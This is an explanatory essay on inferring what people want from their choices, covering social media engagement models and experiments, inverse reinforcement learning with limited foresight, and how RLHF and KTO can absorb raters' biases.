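Social media platforms mostly decide what to show people by predicting what they will engage with. For example, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Ranking posts this way assumes that people who keep scrolling are getting what they want.

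In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away. They deliberately leave out the profit motive and model a platform whose goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only how long they stay.

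### How a session ends

The user sees posts or videos one at a time. Four numbers describe the session:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | The average value of an item to System 2 while it still wants more |
| W | The value to System 2 of what the user could do elsewhere in the time one item takes |
| q | The chance, after each item, that System 2 still wants more |
| p | The chance that an item appeals to System 1, so that the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop |

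Once System 2 has had enough, it gains nothing from further items, but each one still reduces its utility by W. The user can leave only after an item that does not appeal to System 1.

System 2 wants the first item, wants a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of wanted items is therefore 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q), and each brings a net gain of v − W. After the last of them, the user goes on to one unwanted item with probability p, to a second with probability p², and so on. This makes p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average, each of which brings a loss of W. Adding the two parts gives

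expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p).

With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the results for different values of p are:

| p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.71 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | −0.5 |

System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all. It foresees how the session will go and stays away if the expected net utility is negative, so the eight-item session at p = 0.75 never happens. If a platform makes its content steadily more tempting, p rises and sessions lengthen from 5 items to 7.5. At that point the user's expected net gain is zero, and any further rise in p makes the user abruptly quit.

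Kleinberg and colleagues chose the labels "system 1" and "system 2" because they are evocative, and say that they do not rely on the further psychology behind them. They draw more on economists' models of impatience and multiple selves than on dual-process theory. Disputes about that theory therefore do little to weaken the model, which assumes only that people sometimes keep scrolling without deciding to.

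The model is closer to Kahneman's account than Peysakhovich's is in that System 2 has no control while System 1 is engaged, whereas Peysakhovich's dieter weighs up every temptation. But System 2 also predicts its own lapses perfectly, which Kahneman would not expect. This assumption means that the user can never be worse off, on average, with the platform than without it. But a user who believed that p was 0.5 when it was 0.75 would keep opening the app, expecting to gain 1.5 each time but losing 0.5 on average.

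### When engagement misleads

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content on offer is not the best for the user, it must have either a higher p than the best content, or a higher q and a lower v. If its p is not higher, its longer sessions must come from a higher q. Its v must then be lower, because otherwise the user would gain at least as much from it as from the supposedly better content.

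The case of high q and low v involves no temptation. Someone who wants to fix a tap might have to watch a long series of mediocre videos when one good video would have been enough. With p = 0 and W = 1, a user consumes 10 items and gains 2 when v = 1.2 and q = 0.9, but consumes only 5 items and gains 2.5 when v = 1.5 and q = 0.8.

Content that tempts System 1 may also be more enjoyable for System 2, so it is not always bad. Suppose that v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + p, while W and q stay at 1 and 0.8. The user does best at p = 0.55, with a session of 6.2 items and a net utility of 4.0. Engagement is a good guide to the user's utility only up to that point, because beyond it sessions get longer while utility falls. A platform that maximises engagement will go on to p = 0.87, where sessions last almost 12 items and the user gains nothing.

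Engagement is a safe guide for choosing content if no content is very tempting and all of it is about equally valuable. For instance, if every item had a v of 1.5 and p never exceeded 0.1, a user shown the most engaging content would lose at most 0.17 units. But a platform cannot tell from session lengths whether its content meets these conditions.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use satisfaction surveys to check whether people are happier after longer sessions. But longer sessions can have higher average utility even when a change that lengthens sessions leaves the user worse off. In the example with p = 0.5, the average net utility is 0.4 for sessions of two items, 0.6 for four and 2.6 for ten, because very long sessions are mostly ones in which System 2 stayed interested. Raising p to 0.6 would lengthen sessions but lower the user's average gain from 1.5 to 1.0. The researchers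 also propose testing more directly whether changes to the feed that increase engagement reduce satisfaction.

The app's design can also help. A message that suggests taking a break gives System 2 a chance to stop. People who are still interested will carry on, so if many leave straight after the message, the content was probably high in p. A platform could also track visitor numbers alongside session length. If sessions grow longer while fewer people visit, the content may be driving away those who have more valuable ways to spend their time.

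### Paying people to scroll less

The model came without data, but an experiment from 2020 measured how much people overuse social media. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song reported it in *Digital Addiction* (2022) and returned to it in a policy paper, also called *Digital addiction* (2026). They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements. An app recorded how long the participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so "social media" in the results includes ordinary browsing.

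The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less on these apps than the control group, which suggests that use is partly habit. Kleinberg's model does not include habit, since each session in it is independent of the last.

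Another randomly chosen group could choose to set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. In this group, 89% set a limit, and use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. A rational agent would pay nothing for a tool that only removes options.

Allcott and colleagues used these results and an economic model to estimate that people would use social media 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. This estimate depends on the model and is more than twice the reduction that the limits produced. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% said they did not want to change their overall phone use.

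This overuse costs an estimated $4.62 per person every three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. Estimates of users' overall gain from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. The average user therefore seems to resemble the one with p = 0.5, who stays too long but is still better off with the app.

These gains may be misleading, however. Allcott and colleagues cite *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), in which Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that social media seems to benefit users when they are considered individually, but has a negative total effect once harm to non-users is counted. People may stay on a platform they wish did not exist because everyone else is on it. In Kleinberg's model, this would mean a lower W. If W falls from 1 to 0.8 because life off the platform has become lonelier, the net utility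 of the user with p = 0.5 rises from 1.5 to 2.7, even though the feed has not improved.

The experiment has other limitations. It took place early in the pandemic and before short videos became so popular. The researchers guided people through setting limits that matched their own ideal use, and without this guidance the effect would probably have been smaller. The participants were not representative of American adults, though reweighting the sample to match the population increased the estimated overuse.

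Using less social media also did little for people's well-being. The payments improved an overall index by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. They had no significant effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. In a 2025 study by Allcott and others, five weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a similar index by about 0.05 standard deviations.

Participants consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps, which contradicts Kleinberg's assumption of perfect foresight. So people may well keep opening an app that leaves them worse off.

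The difference between temptation and value now matters in court. In March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles decided the first of thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction to go to trial. They found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages. Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it, and engaging if they would be glad to have it. Roughly speaking, an addictive feature raises p and an engaging one raises v. Both can increase the time people spend, so usage figures alone are not enough to tell which kind a feature is.

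### What people click on and what they say they want

Other researchers have compared rankings with people's opinions of individual posts. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

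Readers rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent tweets. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower and judged them much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm ranks their tweets.

This is good evidence that engagement is a poor guide to which political tweets people want. It is weaker evidence about overuse, because the survey questions were about single tweets. Someone might want to see each of twenty tweets and still regret the hour they spent on Twitter. In Kleinberg's terms, the survey measured something like v, whereas the time limits in the 2020 experiment dealt with p.

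In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) looked for the influence of System 1 more directly. They expected people to favour their own social group more when choosing quickly, and they expected algorithms trained on quick choices to learn this bias. In their first laboratory experiment, 981 people picked four films from recommendations by strangers, whose randomly assigned names suggested their race and gender. Some had five minutes and a clock that counted in milliseconds, and others had fifteen minutes. The rushed participants favoured recommendations from their own group by 3.1 percentage points, and the others by 1.4.

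A second experiment with 753 white men did not repeat this pattern. The difference was 0.5 points for rushed participants and 0.8 for the others, and neither was statistically significant. Even so, an algorithm trained on the rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 3.3 places higher than the rest, compared with 1.9 places for one trained on the unrushed choices. Agan and colleagues explain that algorithms average out much of the noise in individual choices, which makes a small bias easier to detect. But an algorithm can also learn a chance pattern and apply it consistently, so this experiment is weak evidence that haste caused the bias.

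They then studied Facebook itself. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each post from a person among the first 60 items in their News Feed. Among posts that a user wanted to see equally, Facebook ranked those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. Among 200 users in India, it ranked posts by friends of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher. The researchers found no such difference in People You May Know, the feature that suggests new friends. In a separate survey, people reported thinking more carefully about whom to add than about which posts to react to.

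The results fit the idea that algorithms learn more bias from less considered behaviour, but Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the two features differ in many other ways. They also asked users how familiar each suggested friend was, not how much the users wanted to add that person, so the two comparisons control for different things. Agan (2025) registered another randomised experiment, also titled *Automating Automaticity*, in July 2025.

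Agan and colleagues propose correcting such biases by collecting ratings from a small sample of users. A platform could use these to predict which kinds of post people click on more or less than their ratings would suggest, and adjust its rankings to compensate. This assumes that the ratings are accurate and that the clicks are biased wherever they differ from the ratings.

People's ratings can be biased too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets per user by how much the user wanted to see them, the new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Users had few polite tweets from the other side to choose from, because the pool was small and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of it. Still,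 the result suggests that some partisanship is deliberate, and that a feed designed for System 2 would not necessarily be fairer.

### Whose wishes count

All these methods need some reason to give System 2's wishes priority. Kleinberg and colleagues simply treat the long-run self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Agan and colleagues call deliberate decisions "preferences" for convenience, and admit that nobody can know a person's true preferences for certain. Giving System 2 priority is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, and scrolling data cannot confirm it.

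Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists for making the same assumption. When someone chooses inconsistently, behavioural economists often treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what they would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, and argue that it implicitly treats a human being as a rational agent, with the consistent preferences the economist needs, trapped inside a psychological shell that produces the errors. They see little reason to believe that such an agent exists.

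Someone might want to spend 20 minutes a day on social media when asked at breakfast, 40 minutes when asked after a hard day at work, and an hour when their friends are online. These answers may all be free of reasoning errors, so correcting the person's errors might still leave three answers. Kahneman's account does not supply an inner rational agent to choose between them, because his System 2 monitors lightly and works with whatever comes to mind. The preferences a person forms using System 2 may therefore depend on the situation too.

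The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended the idea of purified preferences and questioned whether policy should aim only to make it easier for people to choose. In 'On the Econ within', Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied that his defence also implicitly relied on an inner rational agent.

The economist Douglas Bernheim has tried to judge what is good for people directly from their choices, without assuming anything about hidden preferences or objectives behind them. Roughly, his test counts one option as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. This often leaves conflicts between a person's choices unresolved. If someone sets a 30-minute limit every morning but scrolls for an hour on any evening when no limit is in place, the test does not rank either amount above the other.

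Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, develops this approach into a general framework in which economists can set aside choices that rest on a misunderstanding. This could help with scrollers who underestimate their future use, because they misunderstand what they are choosing when they open the app. An economist can discount that choice without claiming that System 2 is the real person. The argument does not cover people who know how long they will scroll and do it anyway.

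Thoma (2021) finds Sugden's critique powerful against most earlier attempts to measure welfare from inconsistent choices. But she argues that the framework Bernheim developed with Antonio Rangel can withstand it if economists rethink why they defer to people's choices.

Another approach is to show people their inconsistent choices and ask which they want to keep. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* reports a trial of this with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. After the students reconsidered, their choices were on average more consistent with almost all of the axioms of rational choice tested. A platform could similarly show users the limit they set in the morning next to the time they spent in the evening, and ask which they would change.

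This leaves the decision to the user, but the question may influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran argue that people often form their preferences when asked, so asking is an intervention. A user who has just seen a chart of wasted evenings may choose a stricter limit than one who has just seen messages from friends.

Optional time limits avoid much of this dispute, because people decide for themselves which of their wishes to enforce. In the 2020 experiment, some participants had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes before they could extend a limit. The temptation might fade during the wait, but anyone who still wanted to scroll afterwards could do so. A ranking algorithm cannot leave the decision to the user in the same way, because it has to put some post first. It favours what people do without thinking if it ranks by clicks and viewing time, or what they tell researchers if it ranks by survey answers.

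## Pedestrians and drivers who look only a few steps ahead

People often scroll for too long without deciding to, but they usually cross a road deliberately. Their mistake may be that they don't think far enough ahead. Suppose a player in a street-crossing game earns 5 points for each of the first two steps forward, but loses 500 on the third because a car hits them. A player who looks two steps ahead expects 10 points for crossing and none for waiting, so they cross. If they had looked three steps ahead, they would have expected 10 − 500 = −490 points and waited. An observer who assumes the player has unlimited foresight has to conclude that they would accept a collision for 10 points.

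Kim, Jeong and colleagues tried to avoid this mistake in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026). Their method, SC-AIRL, lets the number of steps a person looks ahead (their horizon) vary with the situation. They fitted it to recordings of people playing two road games.

### One reward, several horizons

SC-AIRL extends adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward function through a contest between two programs. One program plays the game. The other, the discriminator, sees individual moves and estimates the probability that the person made them:

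D(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) / (exp(r(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

Here r is the current estimate of the person's reward function, and π(a | s) is the playing program's probability of making that move. Training alternates between adjusting r so that the discriminator separates the two sources better and adjusting π so that the playing program gets more reward under r. Ideally, training ends when π imitates the person so well that the discriminator does no better than chance.

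Kim and colleagues trained four policies with the same reward function but different horizons: 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for pedestrians, and 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for drivers. A policy with horizon h learns from the rewards of the next h steps and uses a learned estimate, the critic, for all later rewards.

The researchers then froze the reward function and the policies and trained a router, a small network that gives each horizon a probability p(h | s) in each situation. The prediction for the person is a weighted average:

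P(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) πₕ(a | s), summing over horizons h.

The router learns weights that make the person's recorded moves probable. Near a vehicle, for example, pedestrians stood still 36% of the time. The policies with horizons of 2 and 3 stood still 35 to 42% of the time in the same situations, and those with horizons of 5 and 10 only 22 to 25%, so the router gives the short horizons more weight there.

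A policy still takes account of what happens beyond its horizon, because the critic estimates the value of those later steps. Kim and colleagues show that if the critic were perfectly accurate, the horizon would make no difference on average to how a policy values its moves. In practice critics are imperfect, so the horizon determines how much a policy depends on their estimates.

### Predicting the next move

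In the first game, 52 adults had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads. They earned points for moving forward and finishing early. If a car hit them, they lost 100, 500 or 1,000 points, depending on its colour. The second set of recordings came from an earlier study in which 47 people drove along a three-lane road. Their score rose with the square of their speed, and 72% of the drives ended in a crash.

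Kim and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person. They held back 8 of the 40 street maps and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios that participants shared, and tested the models only on those. Top-1 accuracy is the share of moves for which the model's most probable action was the one the person took:

| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL, unlimited horizon | 0.549 | 0.629 |
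| One limited horizon (5 steps for pedestrians, 12 for drivers) | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Four horizons, weights fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| SC-AIRL | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.689 | 0.794 |

For pedestrians, most of the gain over standard AIRL came from using a single limited horizon. For drivers, almost half came from letting the horizon vary within an episode. Some of the gain may come from averaging policies rather than from modelling foresight. In one of the driving runs, averaging the four policies with equal weights scored 0.688, compared with 0.624 for standard AIRL and 0.720 with the router. Averaging several imperfect models often improves predictions, and none of the baselines averaged policies that shared the same horizon.

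Behaviour cloning, which copies people's moves without inferring a reward function, predicted better than SC-AIRL in both games. In the held-out driving scenarios, people left the controls alone 79.4% of the time, so a model that always predicted "do nothing" would also have had higher top-1 accuracy than SC-AIRL. That model would miss every lane change, so top-1 accuracy is not very informative when one action is so common.

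When the programs played by themselves, SC-AIRL came closest to people's success rates. For pedestrians, its average gap was 17.8 percentage points, against 19.0 for behaviour cloning and 28.0 for standard AIRL. But each pedestrian had only eight held-out games, so even a perfect model would have been off by about 12 points by chance. Kim and colleagues do not treat these gaps as evidence that the models differ.

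### Better predictions and the inferred reward

SC-AIRL predicted moves better than standard AIRL, but the two methods inferred similar reward functions. The rewards correlated at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. The correlation between two runs of SC-AIRL was only slightly higher, at about 0.80 and 0.87. The improvement therefore came mainly from a better model of how people plan.

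The discriminator's formula gives another reason for caution. If the program imitated the person perfectly, D would be ½ for every move, so exp(r) would equal P and r(s, a) would equal log P(a | s). The reward for a move would then reflect only how often the person makes it. The actual training did not reach perfect imitation. In all ten kinds of street situation that Kim and colleagues compared, the reward was higher for moving forward than for standing still, although participants stood still more often in six of them.

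The policies also received some of the game's own bonuses and penalties at the end of each episode, including a penalty for collisions, so the inferred reward did not have to capture how much people wanted to avoid being hit. Kim and colleagues treat the inferred reward as a description of each person within one game. They do not claim that it is the true reward or that it would carry over to a game that worked differently.

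Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so a stronger test of the inferred rewards would change the game's rules. Rawat and Rust describe an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation, so past sales could not show directly how buyers would respond to a much lower tax. Economists inferred buyers' preferences and used them to predict the response. Researchers could similarly double the penalty for a collision, leave the other inferred rewards unchanged, and check whether the model predicted how pedestrians adapted. Testing on new maps with the same rules is easier, and behaviour cloning can pass that test without inferring what people want.

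### Anxiety and impulsivity

Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred horizons with questionnaire answers. Pedestrians whose horizon varied more between situations reported less anxiety, with a rank correlation of −0.295 (p = 0.033). The correlation weakened to −0.225 (p = 0.108) after the researchers controlled for scores in the game.

The result also depends on how long the router trains. A router trained for less time predicted held-out moves better, but its correlation with anxiety was only −0.08. The researchers chose the longer training partly because it gave more consistent measures of horizon across runs. They also refitted the router to simulated pedestrians whose mix of horizons was the same in every situation. It still produced a correlation of −0.24 with the real participants' anxiety, so a correlation of this size can arise even if nobody adjusts their horizon to the situation.

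Impulsivity was related to how much the horizon changed near a vehicle. For drivers the correlation was +0.290 (p = 0.048), rising to +0.423 (p = 0.003) after controlling for score. For pedestrians it was −0.175 (p = 0.214), or −0.245 (p = 0.080) with the same control. Kim and colleagues explain that the signs are opposite because drivers' horizons tended to lengthen near a vehicle and pedestrians' to shorten, so more impulsive people showed more of the usual change. But the drivers' measure was unreliable, since repeating the training gave values for the same people that correlated only about 0.2 with the first set.

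### Ten steps in Google Maps

Evidence from a much larger set of journeys also seems to favour a limited horizon. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023), which Rawat and Rust describe, compared different horizons for inferring what drivers want from a route. A horizon of ten road segments gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with the standard unlimited horizon.

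In the driver model, the horizon H instead limits how far ahead the driver allows for randomness in later choices. For the first H steps, the driver chooses by a smooth version of the Boltzmann rule that allows for this randomness. After that, the driver takes the best route to the destination. A horizon of one gives the version of the Boltzmann rule that assumes perfect later action, and an infinite horizon gives the method of Ziebart and colleagues. Even at H = 1, the driver knows the whole road network.

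The differences in accuracy were also small. In nine test cities, the method matched a driver's entire route on 50.30% of car trips with a horizon of ten steps, 50.07% with an unlimited horizon and 49.88% with a horizon of one step. Barnes and colleagues hypothesize that people consider every route within some distance and approximate beyond it. Their results show that a shorter horizon reduces computation without making the recommended routes worse.

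Most of the improvement over Google's hand-tuned routes came from a more flexible reward function, including a separate adjustment for every road segment. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closed. The model learned to offset the error with a large reward for driving through the gate. This improved the routes, but an observer who read the reward as a preference would wrongly conclude that people in Nottingham like driving through it.

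### Inferring how much people think

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer how much thinking goes into a choice. Someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one may take the orange star when the path to it is easy to find, and the blue star when the path to the orange one is just as long but harder to work out. A model in which the person searches only a limited number of moves ahead can explain this difference, but the Boltzmann rule cannot, because the true values of the two stars have not changed.

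The method describes a person or group by a distribution over budgets n:

P(a | s) = Σ p(n) πₙ(a | s), summing over budgets n.

This resembles the router's formula, but Jacob and colleagues fit one distribution for each person or group, while Kim and colleagues let the weights depend on the situation. To keep the calculation manageable, Jacob and colleagues use search procedures that can stop at any point and still give an answer, so one long search also yields the predictions for all the shorter ones.

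In simulated mazes, the method recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. But the researchers had generated these moves with their own model, and the method's advantage nearly disappeared with real people. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out, the method identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time when the researchers grouped players by skill, compared with 83.9% for a model with a rationality parameter.

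In chess, the method predicted 44.17% of moves when the researchers grouped players by rating. Another model, which varied how far the search relied on its first guesses, predicted 43.77%, and one with no search predicted 42.06%. The inferred budgets were more informative than these accuracy figures. They rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. The time limit is the best check on the method, because it restricts thinking directly and the researchers know it without looking at the moves.

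The chess result is little evidence about whether an observer can infer what people want, because Jacob and colleagues assumed that everyone wanted to win. They also used about six million moves to learn how valuable each position was before they estimated any budgets. In a bakery, the observer would have to infer the wants and the budget together.

### What a myopic driver reveals

If the observer does know how far ahead someone looks, the limitation can help the observer infer what that person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver who could merge between two other cars. With a horizon of seven steps, the driver merged whether or not they cared much about speed. With a horizon of three or five, a driver who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, while one who cared less still merged. Only the short-sighted driver's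 behaviour therefore revealed their preference.

There were four possible sets of preferences, so an observer with no evidence would give each a probability of 25%. Chan and colleagues measured the average log loss, −log P(true preferences), after the observer had watched the driver:

| Driver's horizon | Log loss | Typical probability of the true preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
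| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The last column is exp(−log loss). The observer learned almost nothing from watching the driver with a horizon of seven. Other biases can also make a person's wants easier to infer. In small random decision problems, every bias that Chan and colleagues simulated did so at some strength, except one based on prospect theory.

The observer benefits only if they know about the person's bias. Suppose a person who looks at most four steps ahead takes a small prize nearby because they do not see a large one further away. An observer who assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the two prizes are worth nearly the same. Chan and colleagues found that such mistakes could leave the observer worse off than making no inference at all.

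An approximately correct model of a person's bias often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias was still better even when its strength was wrong. The observer could also model short-sightedness as steep discounting when the person had a fixed horizon, or the reverse, and still do better. These people were all simulated with one bias each, whereas real people have several at once.

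### How much a wrong model costs

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. When actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, then for any set of observations there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This person departs from the model only at the exact actions the observer happened to record, so Hong and colleagues consider the case contrived and unlikely in practice.

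Their second theorem is more encouraging. It concerns the divergence between the person's action probabilities and those the model would predict from the true reward, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Under certain conditions,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where c measures how sharply the probability of the observed actions falls off as the reward moves away from its best-fitting value. Reducing the error in the model then also reduces the largest possible error in the reward. In simple grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward, with simulated biases or with human players.

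For example, suppose refusing a doughnut is worth 1 unit more to a dieter than eating it, and the dieter's rationality parameter is β = 2. The dieter refuses 88% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 can match this figure only by inferring a difference of 2 units, twice the true value. With the true value, the observer's model would predict 73%, a divergence of 0.067. If the difference could lie anywhere between −2 and 2, c is about 0.07 and the theorem's upper bound on the squared error is 1.9. The actual squared error is 1.

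In this example, the observer predicts the dieter's choices perfectly with the wrong reward. The observer cannot calculate the divergence of 0.067 from the choices, because that requires knowing the true reward. The theorem therefore gives researchers a reason to improve their models of people, but they cannot use it to measure how wrong a particular inference is. It also assumes that only one reward function fits the data best, and so sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

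The theorem's main condition rules out some plausible human behaviour. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as some reward increases, it must not become more likely again as that reward increases further. Peysakhovich's dieter can violate this. The dieter walks straight past a barely tempting doughnut to the kale, takes a detour around a more tempting one, and walks straight towards an irresistible one. As the doughnut becomes more tempting, the first step along the direct path therefore goes from likely to unlikely and back to likely.

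### Short horizons and accessibility

Limited lookahead is closer to Simon's bounded rationality than to Kahneman's account. It is also close to resource-rational analysis, set out by Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths in 2020, which explains human thinking as the best use of limited computational resources. On that view, people should look further ahead when the expected benefit is worth the extra time and effort. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that people adjust their planning to the demands of a task and plan less deeply under time pressure. They also cite a finding that fits less neatly, that people may stop exploring a line of play that begins with a large loss, even if it could turn out well.

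Kahneman's accessibility concerns which things come to mind, and these need not be the nearest in time. A pedestrian might notice a bright red lorry far down the road and miss a grey car that is about to arrive. SC-AIRL could wrongly represent this as a change of horizon. Its router can use any feature of the situation, including how conspicuous the vehicles are, but it can only change the weights on the four policies.

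Kim and colleagues propose testing their measure of foresight by putting people under time pressure. This would not distinguish their account from Kahneman's, since he also expects more intuitive errors when people are rushed. A better experiment would independently vary how far away a car is and how much it stands out, for example by giving some cars a flashing outline unrelated to their speed or the penalty for a collision. If people have a fixed horizon of five steps, they should respond to a dull car three steps away and ignore a flashing one eight steps away. If accessibility matters more, they should tend to do the opposite.

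A resource-rational theorist could reply that a flashing car takes less effort to notice, so it makes sense to consider it first. To keep the test fair, researchers would have to measure the effort of noticing each kind of car in separate trials and use those measurements to predict what people do in the game. They could also increase the penalty for mistakes. Resource-rational people should then look further ahead if they have time to think, whereas Kahneman would expect the dull car to remain easy to miss.

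## People who rate AI answers: biased judgments as training data

Developers of AI models also infer what people want from their choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters typically see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they think is better, and developers train the model on many of these choices. If raters make the errors Kahneman described, the model can learn those errors too.

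### From ratings to a reward model

RLHF usually starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, called the reference model. From the raters' picks, developers train a second network, the reward model, to give a score r(x, y) to each answer y to a prompt x. They assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))),

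and they adjust the scores to make the raters' actual picks as probable as possible. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. It is the Boltzmann rule for two options with β = 1.

Because β is the same for every rating, a careful comparison of two short answers counts as no more reliable than a hurried comparison of two long ones. The choice of 1 as the value is harmless. The units of reward are arbitrary, so setting β to 2 would only halve every score.

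The developers then train the language model to earn a high score without moving too far from the reference model. A weight κ sets the penalty for moving away. (Papers usually call this weight β as well, but it is not the rationality parameter.) Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the best policy for this goal:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/κ),

where π_ref is the reference model.

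RLHF treats all the errors Kahneman described as noise. A rater might judge an answer by its confident tone because its accuracy is harder to assess, accept a first impression without checking it, or change their mind when the wording changes. Scattered errors roughly cancel out, but if most raters make the same error, the reward model learns it as a preference. Suppose 89% of raters prefer an answer that commits the conjunction fallacy, as in the Linda problem. The reward model will score that answer log(0.89/0.11) = 2.1 units higher than the correct one. With a KL penalty weight of κ = 0.1, a common setting, the best policy multiplies the odds in favour of the fallacy by about a billion, so the fully trained model would almost never give the correct answer.

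### KTO and prospect theory

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a different training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which borrows from prospect theory. It needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and it has no separate reward model. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

λ_D × (1 − σ(κ(r − z₀))) for a good answer

λ_U × (1 − σ(κ(z₀ − r))) for a bad answer,

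where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

Here r is log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), which measures how much more probable training has made the answer. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over all the answers the model might now give. A good answer therefore counts as a gain only if its probability has risen by more than this average. The weight κ controls how quickly further gains stop mattering, and λ_D and λ_U set how much good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) answers count.

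For example, suppose κ = 0.1, both λs are 1, and an answer has r = 10. If z₀ is 4, the loss is 0.35 if the answer is good and 0.65 if it is bad. If z₀ is also 10, the loss is 0.5 either way. Measuring r against z₀ discourages the model from making good answers more likely through crude changes that shift everything else too.

Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so the researchers pair each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, average r over these mismatched pairs, and set the average to zero if it is negative. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased but suggest that a person's reference point would be too, because people give extra weight to answers they have recently judged.

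On models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as or better than direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Switching one model from DPO to KTO raised its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 40.0% to 53.5%. Human judges preferred the KTO model's answers to existing reference answers in 72.9% of 214 comparisons, against 62.1% for DPO. With another model, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples.

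These results do not show that KTO describes how raters judge, and it only partly resembles prospect theory. Like prospect theory, it has a reference point and a value curve that flattens for large gains and losses. But it leaves out decision weights, because people do not see the probabilities of a model's possible answers. It also has no loss aversion by default, since it weights good and bad answers equally (both λs are 1). When the researchers gave bad answers twice the weight of good ones, close to Tversky and Kahneman's factor of 2.25, the GSM8K score fell from 53.5% to 47.0% and the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. A coding score rose slightly, from 30.9% to 32.2%.

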